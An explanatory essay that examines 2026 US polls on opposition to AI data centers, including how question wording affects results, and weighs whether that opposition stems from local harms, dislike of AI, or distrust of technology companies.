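# Is American opposition to AI data centers in 2026 really about AI?

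## The Gallup poll and the question it raised

Data centers are buildings full of computers that store and process data. The United States has had them for decades, and until recently any opinion the public had of them was largely favorable, according to the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). Opinion turned against them as technology companies built more and much larger ones for artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2026, 71% of American adults told Gallup that they would oppose an AI data center in their area. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, reports that people in at least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centers in the November elections.

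Most observers agree that the opposition is widespread, but they disagree about why. Some think people object to the data centers' effects on electricity bills, water and noise levels. Others think the buildings have become a symbol of AI, or that the anger comes from a broader distrust of technology companies and big construction projects.

### What an AI data center is, and who approves one

The zoning law of Fairfax County, Virginia, defines a data center as a facility whose large computer systems serve users elsewhere. The definition, which appears in the American Planning Association's *Spotlight on Zoning Practice*, also lists the usual supporting equipment: back-up batteries and generators, cooling units, fire suppression and extra security. According to Hatfield, more than 3,000 data centers were operating in the United States in February 2026, and at least 1,500 more were in development.

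An AI data center mainly trains or runs AI models. It differs from older data centers mostly in scale. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts a traditional data center at 10 to 25 megawatts of power and the big AI ones at more than 100 megawatts, which is as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households use. The largest one under construction could use as much as 2 million households. A handful of companies, chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, build the biggest sites. The industry calls them hyperscalers.

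Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so using more power requires more cooling. Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* cites an IEA estimate that by 2027 a single rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Many sites use water to carry the heat away. NACo (2026), the national association of county governments, warns its members that the power and cooling systems of modern data centers may affect the local grid and water supplies.

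*Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that 87% of the US data centers now running are in urban areas, but most new ones will be in rural areas. A rural site can still be near a city. *Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the country are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people.

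A county or city usually uses zoning, the local law on what owners may build where, to decide whether to allow a data center. McElfish (2024) describes the main routes in slides for the Environmental Law Institute. If the local code permits data centers "by right", officials only check the plans against the written rules, without a hearing. A project that needs a special exception or rezoning goes to a legislative hearing. Some places also use conditional use permits. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers* explains that the developer must meet the conditions that the local government sets, and can lose the permit by breaking them. Older zoning codes often do not mention data centers, according to the National League of Cities' *Data Centers Fact Sheet* (2025), so local officials must decide case by case which rules apply.

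The Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) estimates that rezoning in that state takes 12 to 24 months, a preliminary plan another 12 to 18, and the final building permit only one or two. The county council, the planning board and agency staff all take part in the review, and the developer needs separate permits for things like water use and stormwater. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), an advocacy group that works on data center cases, calls local zoning power the best and sometimes the only chance communities have to influence a project. A poll question about a data center "in your area" is therefore close to a choice that many people could face.

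### What Gallup asked

Gallup polled U.S. adults about data center construction for the first time between March 2 and March 18, 2026. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* gives the sample size as 1,000. Gallup asked about "the construction of a data center in your area" and, in the same sentence, gave the purpose as "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." The four possible answers ranged from strongly in favor to strongly opposed.

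*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), which Gallup published in May, reported that 48% were strongly opposed, 23% somewhat opposed, 20% somewhat in favor and 7% strongly in favor. Gallup copied the form of the question from its long-running one about nuclear power plants, which 53% opposed in the same survey.

The groups differed more in how strongly they objected than in whether they objected. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were opposed, but 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans. Strong opposition was also higher among women (55%) than men (43%). Total opposition was higher in the Midwest (76%) and South (75%) than in the East (68%) and West (63%). Jones found no meaningful differences in total opposition by age, race, education or income, or between cities and rural areas.

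He read the result as a "not in my backyard" (NIMBY) attitude, meaning opposition to a project nearby but not elsewhere. Gallup's question cannot show that, because it covered only the respondent's own area. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports a poll of 2,702 registered voters, taken three weeks later, in which respondents were also asked about the country as a whole. About 53% opposed building data centers in the country at all, 65% opposed them in their local area, and 73 to 74% opposed them on property near their homes. NIMBY in the strict sense explains the rise from 53% to 65%, but most people who opposed data centers in their area probably opposed them nationally too.

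### Why other polls give other levels

Polls from 2026 put local opposition to data centers anywhere from 28% to 75%. Some of the spread comes from timing, since opinion soured quickly over the year, but much of it comes from differences in the questions.

Gallup reported four answers, two for and two against, that add up to 98%, so almost everyone took a side. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) covers a survey from February and March in which people could also say that they neither supported nor opposed new data centers in their area. In that survey, only 49% were opposed and 21% were in favor. Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed, compared with 72% in Gallup's poll. If the people who chose neither side lean the way everyone else does, the neutral option accounts for nearly the whole gap in opposition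 between the two polls.

The University of Virginia came closer to repeating Gallup's question. In June, it asked 3,200 adults in almost the same words, with AI named, but added "no opinion" to the answers. About 65% were opposed, six points fewer than in Gallup's poll. Opposition had probably grown by June, so the extra answer may have lowered the figure by more than six points.

A middle answer does not explain everything, because three polls still come out close to even after the same correction. They are a YouGov survey for researchers at Harvard and MIT (Axios, *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*, 2026); a POLITICO poll by the firm Public First (Plautz and Marshall, *What do people know about data centers?*, 2026); and a poll by the consultancy Milltown Partners (Axios, *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, 2026). The table compares them with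 the others and with a November poll from Rasmussen Reports (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*). Its last column leaves out everyone who did not take a side.

| Poll | Date | Place in the question | Support | Oppose | Opposed among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, in Axios | November 2025 | your area | 40% | 32% | 44% |
| Public First, in Plautz and Marshall | January 2026 | within three miles of home | 37% | 28% | 43% |
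| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | your area | 21% | 49% | 70% |
| Gallup, in Jones | March 2026 | your area | 27% | 71% | 72% |
| Change Research | April 2026 | local area | 25–26% | 65% | 72% |
| Milltown Partners, in Axios | published June 2026 | near home | 38% | 34% | 47% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November 2026 | your community | 35% | 57% | 62% |

The YouGov and Public First polls are the oldest in the table, and opinion may have been milder then. Milltown's result is harder to explain because it came out in June, when the University of Virginia was finding about 65% opposed. Its date and its middle answer can't account for a gap that large, but its sample or the questions asked earlier in the interview might. Even so, 49% of Milltown's respondents supported a temporary halt to new construction, and only 16% opposed one.

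What people read just before answering seems to affect their answers a lot. In December 2025, one month after the YouGov survey in the table, YouGov surveyed 2,247 registered voters for the California Institute of Technology. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports the results. Everyone first read a short text about very large data centers for training AI, which said that one Microsoft site in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a single month. More than 60% then opposed such a center in their area, compared with 32% in November, even though more than a quarter chose "not sure". The text does not explain the whole difference, because the December survey covered registered voters rather than all adults and asked about the largest kind of site, but it is still the most obvious difference between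 the two surveys.

A friendlier introduction to the question may lower opposition. In June, Rasmussen Reports told likely voters that the computer industry was building data centers "needed to meet the demand driven by artificial intelligence systems" (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2026). In that poll 52% were opposed, well below Gallup's level, although Rasmussen's question also mentioned AI.

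Change Research tested whether mentioning AI raises opposition to data centers. One version of its question described them as powering technologies such as AI, and the other only as places that store information and process data. Nationally, 55% opposed building them when the question mentioned AI, and 51% did when it didn't. The difference was minimal for building in the local area or on property near home. Plautz and Marshall report a much bigger drop in support, of about 20 points among Democrats and undecided voters, when the question changed from building more data centers to a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building them. But that change introduced Trump and AI together, and a political scientist they interviewed thought Trump's name caused most of the drop among those voters.

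On this evidence, Gallup would probably have found a large majority against local construction even if its question had not mentioned AI. That is weaker evidence about motives than it may seem, because by the spring of 2026 respondents could easily have thought of AI when they heard the words "data center".

Opinions that change this much with the wording of a question are often weakly held. Roughly a quarter of the people in the January POLITICO poll did not know what a data center is or gave a wrong answer, and some thought it was a place where the public can play virtual reality games. Only 21% felt very confident in their answers about data centers. Strong opposition varies less between polls. It was 48% in Gallup's poll and 45% in both the University of Virginia's and a Decision Desk poll described in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Gallup's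 71% is best read as the share who oppose an AI data center when they have to choose. A little under half of the country seems to be firmly opposed, largely regardless of how the question is worded.

### Four things "about AI" can mean

None of these figures shows whether the opposition is about AI, partly because "about AI" can mean several things, and a person's opposition can fit one meaning but not another.

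Opposition to data centers can be about AI in the sense that AI is the reason opponents give. This is the easiest sense to check, because a pollster can ask people for their reasons. When Gallup asked in April, half of opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and power, while 14% mentioned a dislike or distrust of AI and 12% mentioned AI replacing workers, according to Engadget. Judging by the reasons people give, most of the opposition is not about AI.

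It can also mean that people's attitudes to AI caused their opinion, whether or not they mention AI or notice its influence. Someone who already dislikes AI may pay more attention to stories about dry wells, believe them more readily, and then sincerely give water as the reason. Counting the reasons people give will miss this influence. Correlations provide some evidence of it. Clark and Halsey found that people who used AI chatbots at least moderately often were about 20% more supportive of data centers than those who did not. But chatbot users also differ in other ways, and one survey cannot show which difference explains their greater support.

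A stricter meaning is that people would accept the same building if it did not serve AI. The size, power lines and cooling would have to stay the same too, or the comparison would change two things at once. Few polls have tried anything like this. Change Research's two versions come nearest, but they held none of those features fixed. Opposition can be about AI in this sense even if people do not fear AI. Someone might put up with the noise from a data center that stores hospital records but not from one that runs a chatbot, because he thinks the chatbot is not worth the trouble.

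Finally, a data center can be a symbol, and opposing it can be a way to object to AI as a whole. Few people ever get a vote on AI, which is mostly software owned by companies far away, but a data center has a physical location and often a public hearing. In the Milltown poll, only 8% of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home. That fits the symbolic explanation, but it fits others equally well, since people can also worry about their own water after reading about water problems elsewhere.

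Carol, a hypothetical resident of a farming county, gets her water from a well. Her son lost his job as an illustrator, and she blamed AI, so she joined an online group critical of it. There she read that data centers drain aquifers. When a developer asked the county to rezone 500 acres down the road for one, she went to the hearing and spoke for three minutes about her well, without mentioning AI. By then she was sure her well would run dry, and she would have fought the same building if a bank had wanted it for its records. But on the way home she told a friend that it was the first time anyone had let her vote against AI, or at least speak against it.

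Carol's opposition is about AI in the causal sense, since she would not have gone looking without her son's story. It is also about AI in the symbolic sense, but not in the stated or same-building senses. Gallup would count her simply as someone who is strongly opposed and worried about water.

Two analysts could agree on every number in the Gallup report and still disagree about Carol. One holds the local-harms reading, that people oppose data centers because of what they believe the buildings do to bills, water, noise, land and air. This analyst can point to what she said at the hearing, and to the bank. The other holds the AI reading, that people oppose data centers mainly because they oppose or fear AI, and can point to her son and to the drive home. The two are using "about" in different senses, and more polling of the same kind will not resolve their disagreement.

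Her neighbor likes AI, has city water and pays a fixed price for his electricity. He went to the same hearing because he does not believe that a company the size of Amazon will keep its promises to a small county. He fits the distrust reading, in which people oppose technology companies, big money or large construction in general. His view is not about AI in any of the four senses, but Gallup would have counted him in the 71% too.

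## The competing explanations and who holds them

Most people who have tried to explain the opposition already had strong views about AI, technology companies or the environment, and their explanations tend to match those views. The blogger Andy Masley complained in August 2026 that critics of big tech say the public is turning on big tech, people who worry about AI safety say the public shares their worry, and people who think AI is a fraud say Americans have realized that the country is investing in something stupid.

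*Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes the protests as the outline of a working-class coalition that many on the left "have always dreamed of". On the right, Harsanyi (2026), in *Luddites are winning the data center debate*, blames activists who, in his view, have long spread environmental alarm to stop modernization.

Masley thinks people oppose data centers because of what they believe about data centers. He has written a lot about why he thinks many of those beliefs are wrong, so it would suit him if they drove the opposition. That doesn't make his explanation false, and he tells readers to treat it with some skepticism. But he also thinks AI could become extremely dangerous very soon, and he would have found it more satisfying to learn that the public agreed with him.

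### Local harms: people mean what they say

Masley thinks commentators should believe the reasons opponents give. In the polls he cites, opponents mostly complain about the effects of the buildings, and at least three quarters of them don't mention AI even in open-ended answers. He considers it more respectful to take voters' complaints at face value, and then tell them where he thinks they are mistaken, than to guess at secret motives that match the commentator's own.

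Masley adds that the opposition isn't mainly about AI, "at least not consciously". This is a large concession, because a dislike of AI could still have made people more willing to believe the complaints. To rule that out, he needs another explanation for those beliefs, and he attributes them to the news.

He argues that for several years nearly every outlet ordinary Americans trust told them that strange new buildings were using disturbing amounts of water and energy. He lists more than a dozen such stories from 2023 to 2025, including one in the Washington Post about the bottle of water a chatbot supposedly uses to write an email and one in the New York Times about people whose taps ran dry after Meta built next door. He accepts that some stories are legitimate, and he counts the pollution from Elon Musk's site in Memphis among the biggest real problems any data center has caused in recent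 years.

Masley considers other claims misleading or false. His main example is the claim that data centers raised electricity bills by 267%. He says the figure was the increase in the wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a recently closed nuclear plant in New York. News outlets and then politicians, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, repeated it as if it described household bills.

Reporters also interviewed worried residents without checking how a site's water or power use compared with everything else in the area. Millions of viewers saw sympathetic people with alarming stories, which spread further on social media, and nobody corrected the mistakes. Masley thinks that by the time developers reached many more towns, educated people took it for granted that data centers were bad for their neighbors, and anyone who disagreed sounded like a conspiracy theorist. He gives AI a small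 role, in that people's opinions of it are too mixed to give them much reason to check what they have heard about data centers. He also suspects that some people now simply enjoy joining in.

This account doesn't fully explain the timing. The stories Masley lists began in 2023, but in the YouGov survey of November 2025, slightly more people supported a data center in their area than opposed one. Masley answers that the coverage mattered once construction sped up and people found that their own communities were considering data centers. That is plausible, but it means something besides the coverage also had to change in late 2025 or early 2026 for opinion to turn. AI products were spreading quickly in the same months.

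Masley has withdrawn a more direct piece of evidence, a survey that he thought showed support rising by 31 points once voters learned that a data center would reuse the same water for ten years. Such a jump would have suggested that worry about water was causing the opposition. But a reader pointed out that the survey had found that 31% of respondents became more supportive, by an unknown amount. Masley offers no other direct evidence that people change their minds about data centers when they change their minds about the harms.

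The pseudonymous writer Cremieux has presented evidence that arguments about costs and benefits persuade only a few percent of people, which seems to weaken the local-harms reading. Masley could reply that the beliefs are now "locked in" because people think the experts agree with them, so a few sentences in a survey won't change their minds. But that reply protects his theory from the most obvious test, because he could then say the beliefs caused the opposition whether or not corrections work.

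He gets better support from Schneier and Sanders (2026). In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, they want the public to confront the wealth and political influence of AI companies, and they worry that a focus on data centers distracts from this. Yet they say that local opponents have legitimate concerns about land, energy prices and the local environment. By Masley's standard, this is useful testimony because it doesn't suit their own argument. They also write that opposition seems fiercest in lower-income communities, which they attribute to anger at an unfair bargain. Gallup found no meaningful difference by income in total opposition, although poorer communities could still be protesting more.

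If people oppose data centers because of alarming stories, they might stop when the stories do. The technology writer Andrew Sharp expects something like this, and compares the opposition to the campaign against fracking, a method of drilling for oil and gas that many Americans once feared would poison their water. He says the drilling went ahead and most of the critics forgot about it. Heer (2026), in *Is Data Centre Criticism Sustainable?*, replies that the critics went quiet without changing their minds. In a Pew survey from the spring of 2025, 51% of Americans still opposed more fracking and 45% supported it. Data centers could follow the same course, with construction continuing and most people still against it.

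### AI: the building is where people can say no

According to the AI explanation, many people oppose proposed data centers because they dislike or fear AI, know that data centers run it, and have almost no other way to act on how they feel. Axios wrote that data centers have become "a stand-in for broader anger at an AI future" when commenting on a poll by Milltown Partners, which advises leading AI labs.

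Masley would accept at least a weak form of the first step, since he describes Americans as skeptical of AI but with mixed views. The second step is true of many people, though in January about a quarter of the public could not correctly say what a data center is. The dispute is over the last step. Data centers may be a good place to fight AI even if most people who oppose them don't have that in mind.

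The writer and organizer Astra Taylor describes data centers as a choke point for the AI industry. A town council can't do anything about a chatbot, but it can often refuse AI companies the land, electricity and permits they need. People can then use the refusal to force a wider argument about who gets the land and water and who governs AI. Investors seem to take the threat seriously. Mathis reports in *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* that the investment bank Jefferies told clients that canceled projects were "sapping confidence" among AI investors.

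The choke-point argument gives people who oppose AI a reason to join local fights, but it doesn't show that the residents already involved opposed AI. Taylor's own explanation is broader and doesn't depend on whether they did. In May 2026 she and Saul Levin, host of *The Hum*, wrote a Guardian article headlined *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech*, followed by "it's about democracy". They reject the charge of nimbyism and say the movement is about whether ordinary people have a say in fundamental decisions. Taylor told The New Republic that Americans are frustrated partly because companies build data centers without residents' knowledge or consent.

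That complaint would apply just as well to a prison or a pipeline. Taylor wants democratic control of AI, and she thinks many people are more skeptical of the technology than its promoters assume. But if residents are angry because nobody asked them, AI is only what set off the fight. Others describe the conflict in much the same way. In the podcast interview *How Communities Are Fighting AI Data Centers and Winning*, the host Kelly Hayes (2026) and Levin discuss "unlikely coalitions" of people resisting corporate and political pressure on their communities. A Brookings (2026) article calls the conflict a fight over whether democratic institutions or the owners of AI's infrastructure will hold power.

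The campaign Down With Data Centers objects to AI much more directly. It is planning protests around the world for January 23 and 24, 2027, and calls data centers "the central nervous system of the entire AI project". Its organizers say the buildings enable mass job losses, permanent surveillance, automated weapons and disinformation. In Common Dreams' *Down With Data Centers* (2026), they say they want to stop the build-out before big tech's tools are in every classroom and household.

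The same campaign's organizers want to stop AI, and they plan to protest by highlighting what data centers do to water, energy, the climate and nearby communities. If a resident hears about the water from them, believes it and repeats it to a pollster, the pollster will record a worry about water, even though the worry started with someone else's opposition to AI. This is one way AI could cause opposition without appearing among the stated reasons. Campaigners are a tiny and unusual part of the public, so it is unclear how often this happens.

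Some politicians also link their opposition to data centers with concerns about AI. In a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said her proposed national moratorium would last until Congress had addressed "several of the key areas of harm AI poses". Someone concerned only about electricity bills would want the moratorium to end once customers were protected from higher bills.

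Other writers use the two descriptions interchangeably. Huq's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026) begins with the local votes of November, which he calls a reaction against data centers, though his title refers to a pushback against AI. Better Future Media's *A nationwide movement against AI data centers is starting to win* (2026) also moves between "data centers" and the race to scale AI. A vote against a data center is a setback for AI companies, but that does not show what the voters were thinking.

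Masley has two objections to the view that the opposition is really about AI. The first is based on the reasons opponents state. The second is that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since about the time ChatGPT came out, while opinion of data centers collapsed within a year. He thinks such steady concern can't explain such a sudden drop.

Long-standing dislike of AI can explain new opposition to data centers if something else changed alongside it. A person may have disliked AI since 2023 without thinking much about it, then lost a client to it or seen it all over her child's homework. Her opinion hasn't changed, but its salience, meaning how much it is on her mind, has risen. Alternatively, nothing about her may have changed, but in 2026 a developer gave her something to vote against for the first time. Masley's partial answer is that the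 share of people who haven't heard much about AI has stayed at around half. But someone can care more about AI without hearing more about it, so that figure doesn't settle whether salience rose.

### Distrust: people expect a catch

The broadest version of the distrust explanation is that a data center combines many things Americans already dislike. It serves AI, a big technology company usually owns or rents it, and it holds data, possibly their own. It also involves huge sums of money, is large and often ugly, and employs few people once it is finished. None of these has to be decisive, because together they make people suspicious enough to look for a catch.

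On this view, distrust comes before the complaints about water and noise. People assume the developer is hiding something and settle on whichever problem they hear about. If the developer answers that one, they move on to another. The nondisclosure agreements that some companies ask local officials to sign start to look sinister, when they might otherwise pass without comment. Distrust would also explain why people resist power lines and other projects that do much less harm than a data center.

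The distrust explanation combines six factors, which makes it hard to prove wrong, because one or two of them will fit almost anything people oppose. It is more useful when applied to cases that lack some of them. Amazon warehouses involve a big company, a lot of money and a large, ugly building, yet Masley reports that they are among the most popular buildings in the polls he has seen. Unlike data centers, they employ many people, and nobody thinks of them as storing data or running AI. If the distrust explanation is right, the lack of jobs and the association with data and AI must matter more than the size of the company or the building.

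The journalist Brian Merchant attributes the opposition mainly to anger at technology companies. In *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses* (2026), he argues that Americans are rejecting several of the industry's products at once, including data centers, the surveillance cameras that Flock Safety supplies to police, and Meta's AI-equipped glasses. He sees sustained rage at some of the industry's main goals, and he considers the "techlash" of the late 2010s, when the public turned against social media companies over disinformation, mild by comparison.

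The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) made the same connection a few days earlier, in a column that treats opposition to Flock's cameras and to data centers as parts of one mass movement against big tech's intrusion into everyday life. The column reports that more than 50 municipalities have canceled or rejected contracts with Flock, and that a grand jury refused to indict a man who had destroyed one of its cameras.

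People oppose the cameras even though the devices use almost no water, make no noise and don't affect anyone's electricity bill, so a technology can be unpopular without the harms people attribute to data centers. But the cameras and glasses affect people directly, because the cameras record where people drive and the glasses can film them without their knowledge. People could object to either without being hostile to big tech in general. Merchant's case would be stronger if he showed that the same people oppose the cameras, the glasses and data centers for the same reason, but he shows only that all three are unpopular.

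Masley reasons that if people were opposing data centers to strike back at big tech companies, they would dislike the companies about as much as the data centers and would also fight the companies' other buildings. He finds that neither is true. Most Americans have a favorable opinion of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and even Facebook is viewed more favorably than unfavorably. Polls about "big tech" give worse results, but he suspects that any industry would do badly with "big" in front of its name, since people may well dislike "big ag" and still love farmers.

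He is unconvinced by the obvious reply that people accept the warehouses because they like quick deliveries. In his view, someone who wanted to limit Amazon's power over daily life would have every reason to fight the building that brings its services closest to home.

These are good arguments against revenge as a motive, but people can distrust a company without wanting revenge. Carol's neighbor might order from Amazon every week, think well of it and still not believe its engineers about the aquifer. Favorability ratings mostly measure whether people like a company or its products, not whether they believe what it tells them. The best evidence on trust comes from conversations with residents, which have persuaded some writers that no single explanation is enough.

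### Accounts that mix the readings

*Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* (Garimella, 2026) draws on interviews by the journalist Jasmine Sun. Kiran Garimella, who has been studying data centers for almost a year, writes that the residents Sun met refused to believe nearly every corporate promise, including efficient cooling, new jobs and tax revenue, though they didn't argue that the numbers were wrong. Offers of money made them more suspicious, because they assumed that a company offering so much must be hiding something.

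Some companies have tried to address the complaints. Garimella notes that Microsoft has promised to pay electricity rates high enough to keep its data centers from raising household bills, and to stop asking for local tax breaks. Anthropic has made a similar promise about the costs its facilities add to the grid. Garimella also thinks there is no good evidence that data centers raised electricity prices significantly through 2024. He argues that if the biggest complaints have the weakest factual support, the real source of the anger must lie elsewhere.

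That doesn't follow, because false beliefs move people just as true ones do. Carol was sure that her well would run dry, and she would have acted the same way whether or not she was right. Masley agrees with Garimella that the facts mostly favor the industry, but concludes the opposite, that people oppose data centers because they sincerely believe things that aren't true. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether residents would drop their objections if someone convinced them that those beliefs were false. The reaction of Sun's residents can't settle this, because nobody convinced them of anything. It does show how much distrust stands in the way, since a company can't correct people's beliefs about water unless they trust it.

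Garimella's other points are more about why the opposition met so little resistance. He writes that American towns have put up with dirtier industries because a factory employed a large part of the town. A giant data center may need only a few hundred technicians and guards once it is running. Hardly anyone except the people paid to build AI has a reason to defend it at a hearing, so even a fairly mild dislike could win.

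The benefits of AI don't make up for the local harms either. Abdul El-Sayed, a congressional candidate in Michigan, told Sun that a data center takes a town's power and threatens its water so that someone else can ask ChatGPT "meaningless questions". The harm he describes is local, but his judgment that it isn't worth bearing depends on what the data center is used for. His argument fits both the local-harms explanation and a modest version of the AI explanation, in which people don't fear AI but don't see why they should suffer for it.

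Garimella thinks this leaves the industry in a loop. Companies say they need far more computing power to produce something that ordinary people would value, such as cures for diseases. That requires data centers, which need local consent, and people won't consent until they see the benefits.

The last part of his explanation is leverage. For about twenty years, he says, technology companies changed society without giving the public any way to object. Now they need land, zoning approval and permits, and ordinary people have some control over all three. This is the same choke point Taylor describes, but from the viewpoint of residents who may not belong to any movement. It would explain why Carol felt she had finally been able to vote against AI, and why opposition could surge in a year when opinions of AI hardly moved. But it doesn't identify the grievance, because people can use the same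 permit hearing to protest about their bills, about AI or about Amazon.

Mike Caulfield, who writes about how people argue and use evidence, agrees with Masley on the main question. His *Note on Masley's "I think the data center backlash..."* (2026) adds an explanation of why this issue in particular took off. He writes that data centers are "like an issue stem cell" because they can turn into almost any other issue. In a farming area the story is about lost farmland, and in a poor city neighborhood it is about pollution. In a town that hoped for a factory or cheap housing, it is about getting a data center instead. He connects this to political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's idea that one way to win a fight is to make it part of everyone else's fights.

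If Caulfield is right, the opposition may not be about any one thing. A national majority could consist of many smaller groups that oppose data centers for different reasons. That would also explain how so many commentators could each find their own cause in the opposition.

His second observation is that data centers had no partisan identity. Most Americans know how people on their side are supposed to feel about a coal plant or a wind farm, and this limits how unpopular either can get. But people heard dozens of bad stories about data centers before any politician they trusted had taken a position, so party loyalty didn't keep support from falling in either party. This explanation doesn't require people to hate data centers more than coal.

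Caulfield disagrees with Masley about AI. He suggests that stories about AI data centers may seem important to the reporters, researchers and people with large online followings who decide which stories the public hears, because AI has affected them more directly than most people. Professors have to deal with chatbot-written essays, reporters fear that publishers will use AI against their unions, and online creators now compete with large numbers of AI-made videos. Caulfield contrasts this with the government's announcement in June 2026 of the first new coal plants since 2013, which got a single round of coverage. He says he means a shared sense of what makes a good story, not bias.

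Masley uses the media coverage of data centers to argue that the public's beliefs about them don't come from its feelings about AI. But if journalists covered data centers so heavily because of their own feelings about AI, then AI is still an indirect cause of those beliefs. A reader could be indifferent to AI and still oppose a nearby data center because AI had unsettled the journalists who write the news.

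Zac Hill, another commentator, compares today's fight to a dispute over the National Data Center, which an advisory committee proposed in 1965 to bring together statistical records from many federal agencies. The plan caused an outcry over privacy, and the government never built the center. Hill quotes the legal scholar Arthur R. Miller, who wrote about privacy at the time and called the proposals a "lightning rod" for people's vague discontent with the computer revolution. Hill thinks something similar is happening now and that the current fight is "at best tangentially about AI".

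The parallel does show that a computer center can attract anger that people feel toward something larger and harder to reach. Computers were entering offices everywhere, but nobody could hold a hearing on computers in general. It is less clear whether this helps Hill's argument. If the National Data Center stood for the computer revolution, today's data centers could just as easily stand for AI, which is the AI reading. The critics of the 1960s also objected to the center's purpose, because they feared what the government would do with all those records in one place. They were hardly concerned with its effect on the neighbors. In that respect, their objection was closer to opposing AI than to worrying about a nearby well.

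All these writers reject the idea that China is behind the opposition, an explanation that became popular in the technology industry in the summer of 2026. Masley thinks the opposition is almost entirely homegrown. Merchant treats the accusation as a sign that the industry is in denial. Garimella accepts that foreign accounts have almost certainly amplified some of the anger, but says the best evidence suggests bots aren't driving it.

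### What each explanation predicts

The easiest way to tell the three main explanations apart is to ask which single change to a proposed data center would win people over. The table shows three variations on a large AI data center proposed by a company like Amazon.

| Reading | Residents become convinced that it won't affect bills, water or noise | The same building stores ordinary records and runs no AI | An institution that residents trust owns and runs it |
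|---|---|---|---|
| Local harms | Most opposition disappears | Little change | Little change, unless residents then expect less harm |
| AI | Little change | Most opposition disappears | Little change |
| Distrust | Some opposition remains, because people expect another catch | Some change, because AI is one of the things they distrust | Much of the opposition disappears |

In practice the changes are hard to separate. Residents will believe a promise about water only if they trust whoever makes it, so a test of the first column can end up testing the third. The second column has a similar problem. Masley notes that AI data centers poll worse than traditional ones, which fits the AI reading. But he points out that people may also know that the new AI sites are far larger, and a larger building can do more local harm.

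Chip factories may be a better case because comparing them with traditional factories avoids the usual contrast between a busy workplace and a nearly empty warehouse of machines. According to Masley, 11% more people oppose a factory that makes computer chips than oppose a traditional factory. He allows that the extra 11% may be objecting to AI or big tech. If so, the effect is real but small compared with the gap between data centers and everything else. Chip factories also have a reputation for using water and chemicals, which could account for some of the difference.

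The mixed accounts also lead to predictions. If Garimella is right, larger payments to towns will fail or backfire, while visible benefits from AI would reduce opposition even if the data centers stayed the same. If Caulfield is right, opinion should split along party lines once leading Republicans and Democrats take clearly opposite positions, and opposition should then fall in one party even if neither the data centers nor AI changes. Sharp's comparison with fracking implies that the anger will fade as attention moves elsewhere. Merchant doesn't expect it to fade, because he thinks people will keep encountering the industry's products every day.

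## The reasons opponents give

In April 2026, a month after it found that 71% of adults would oppose an AI data center in their area, Gallup asked people why. People answered in their own words, and Gallup sorted the answers into categories afterwards. The results are therefore a good guide to what comes to opponents' minds.

### What opponents told Gallup

Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use. Jones reports that 18% mentioned water and 18% mentioned energy, so at least 14% mentioned resources without naming either. Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them* lists the other answers in this category, which include waste, general harm to the environment, and the loss of farmland or wildlife.

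The table combines the figures in Jones and Zeale with those in The Washington Times (2026).

| What opponents mentioned | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Use of resources, including water (18%) and energy (18%) | 50% |
| Quality of life, such as traffic, property values, health and better uses for the land | 22% |
| Cost of living, including utility bills | 20% |
| Pollution of air and water, and noise | 16% |
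| Economic impacts, probably including the 12% who mentioned jobs or AI replacing workers | 14% |
| Negative views of AI | 14% |
| Specific concerns about AI, such as misuse, ethics, privacy and relying on it too much | 13% |

The shares add up to 149%, so many people gave more than one kind of reason. Most answers are about the building and its effects on people nearby, as the local-harms reading predicts.

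Supporters didn't talk much about AI either. Two-thirds mentioned economic benefits, and 55% mentioned jobs in particular. Only 17% mentioned technological advantages.

Some complaints about resources may contain a judgment about AI, as El-Sayed's remark about "meaningless questions" did. If an opponent wrote "waste of water" because he thinks AI mostly produces spam, Gallup would presumably have counted him under resources rather than AI.

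### How many of them mention AI

Masley estimates that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI. He gives a range because he doesn't know how much Gallup's two AI categories overlap: negative views of AI (14%) and specific concerns (13%). The total is 14% if everyone with a specific concern also expressed a negative view, and 27% if nobody did both. His claim that "at least three quarters" didn't mention AI is therefore slightly too high, since 27% would leave only 73%.

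Zac Hill, who compared the dispute to the fight over the National Data Center, puts the figure at 41% at most. He probably added the 14% who mentioned economic impacts to Masley's 27%. If so, the two writers agree about Gallup's numbers and disagree only about whether worries over jobs count as worries about AI.

Some of them surely do. Someone who wrote only that AI would take her job may not be counted in either of the categories Masley used, so the real figure could be higher than 27%. But the 12% who mentioned jobs may also include people who complained that a data center employs hardly anyone, which is a complaint about the building. The figure would reach 41% only if everyone in the economic category was thinking of AI and nobody appeared in more than one of the three categories, so it is almost certainly lower than that.

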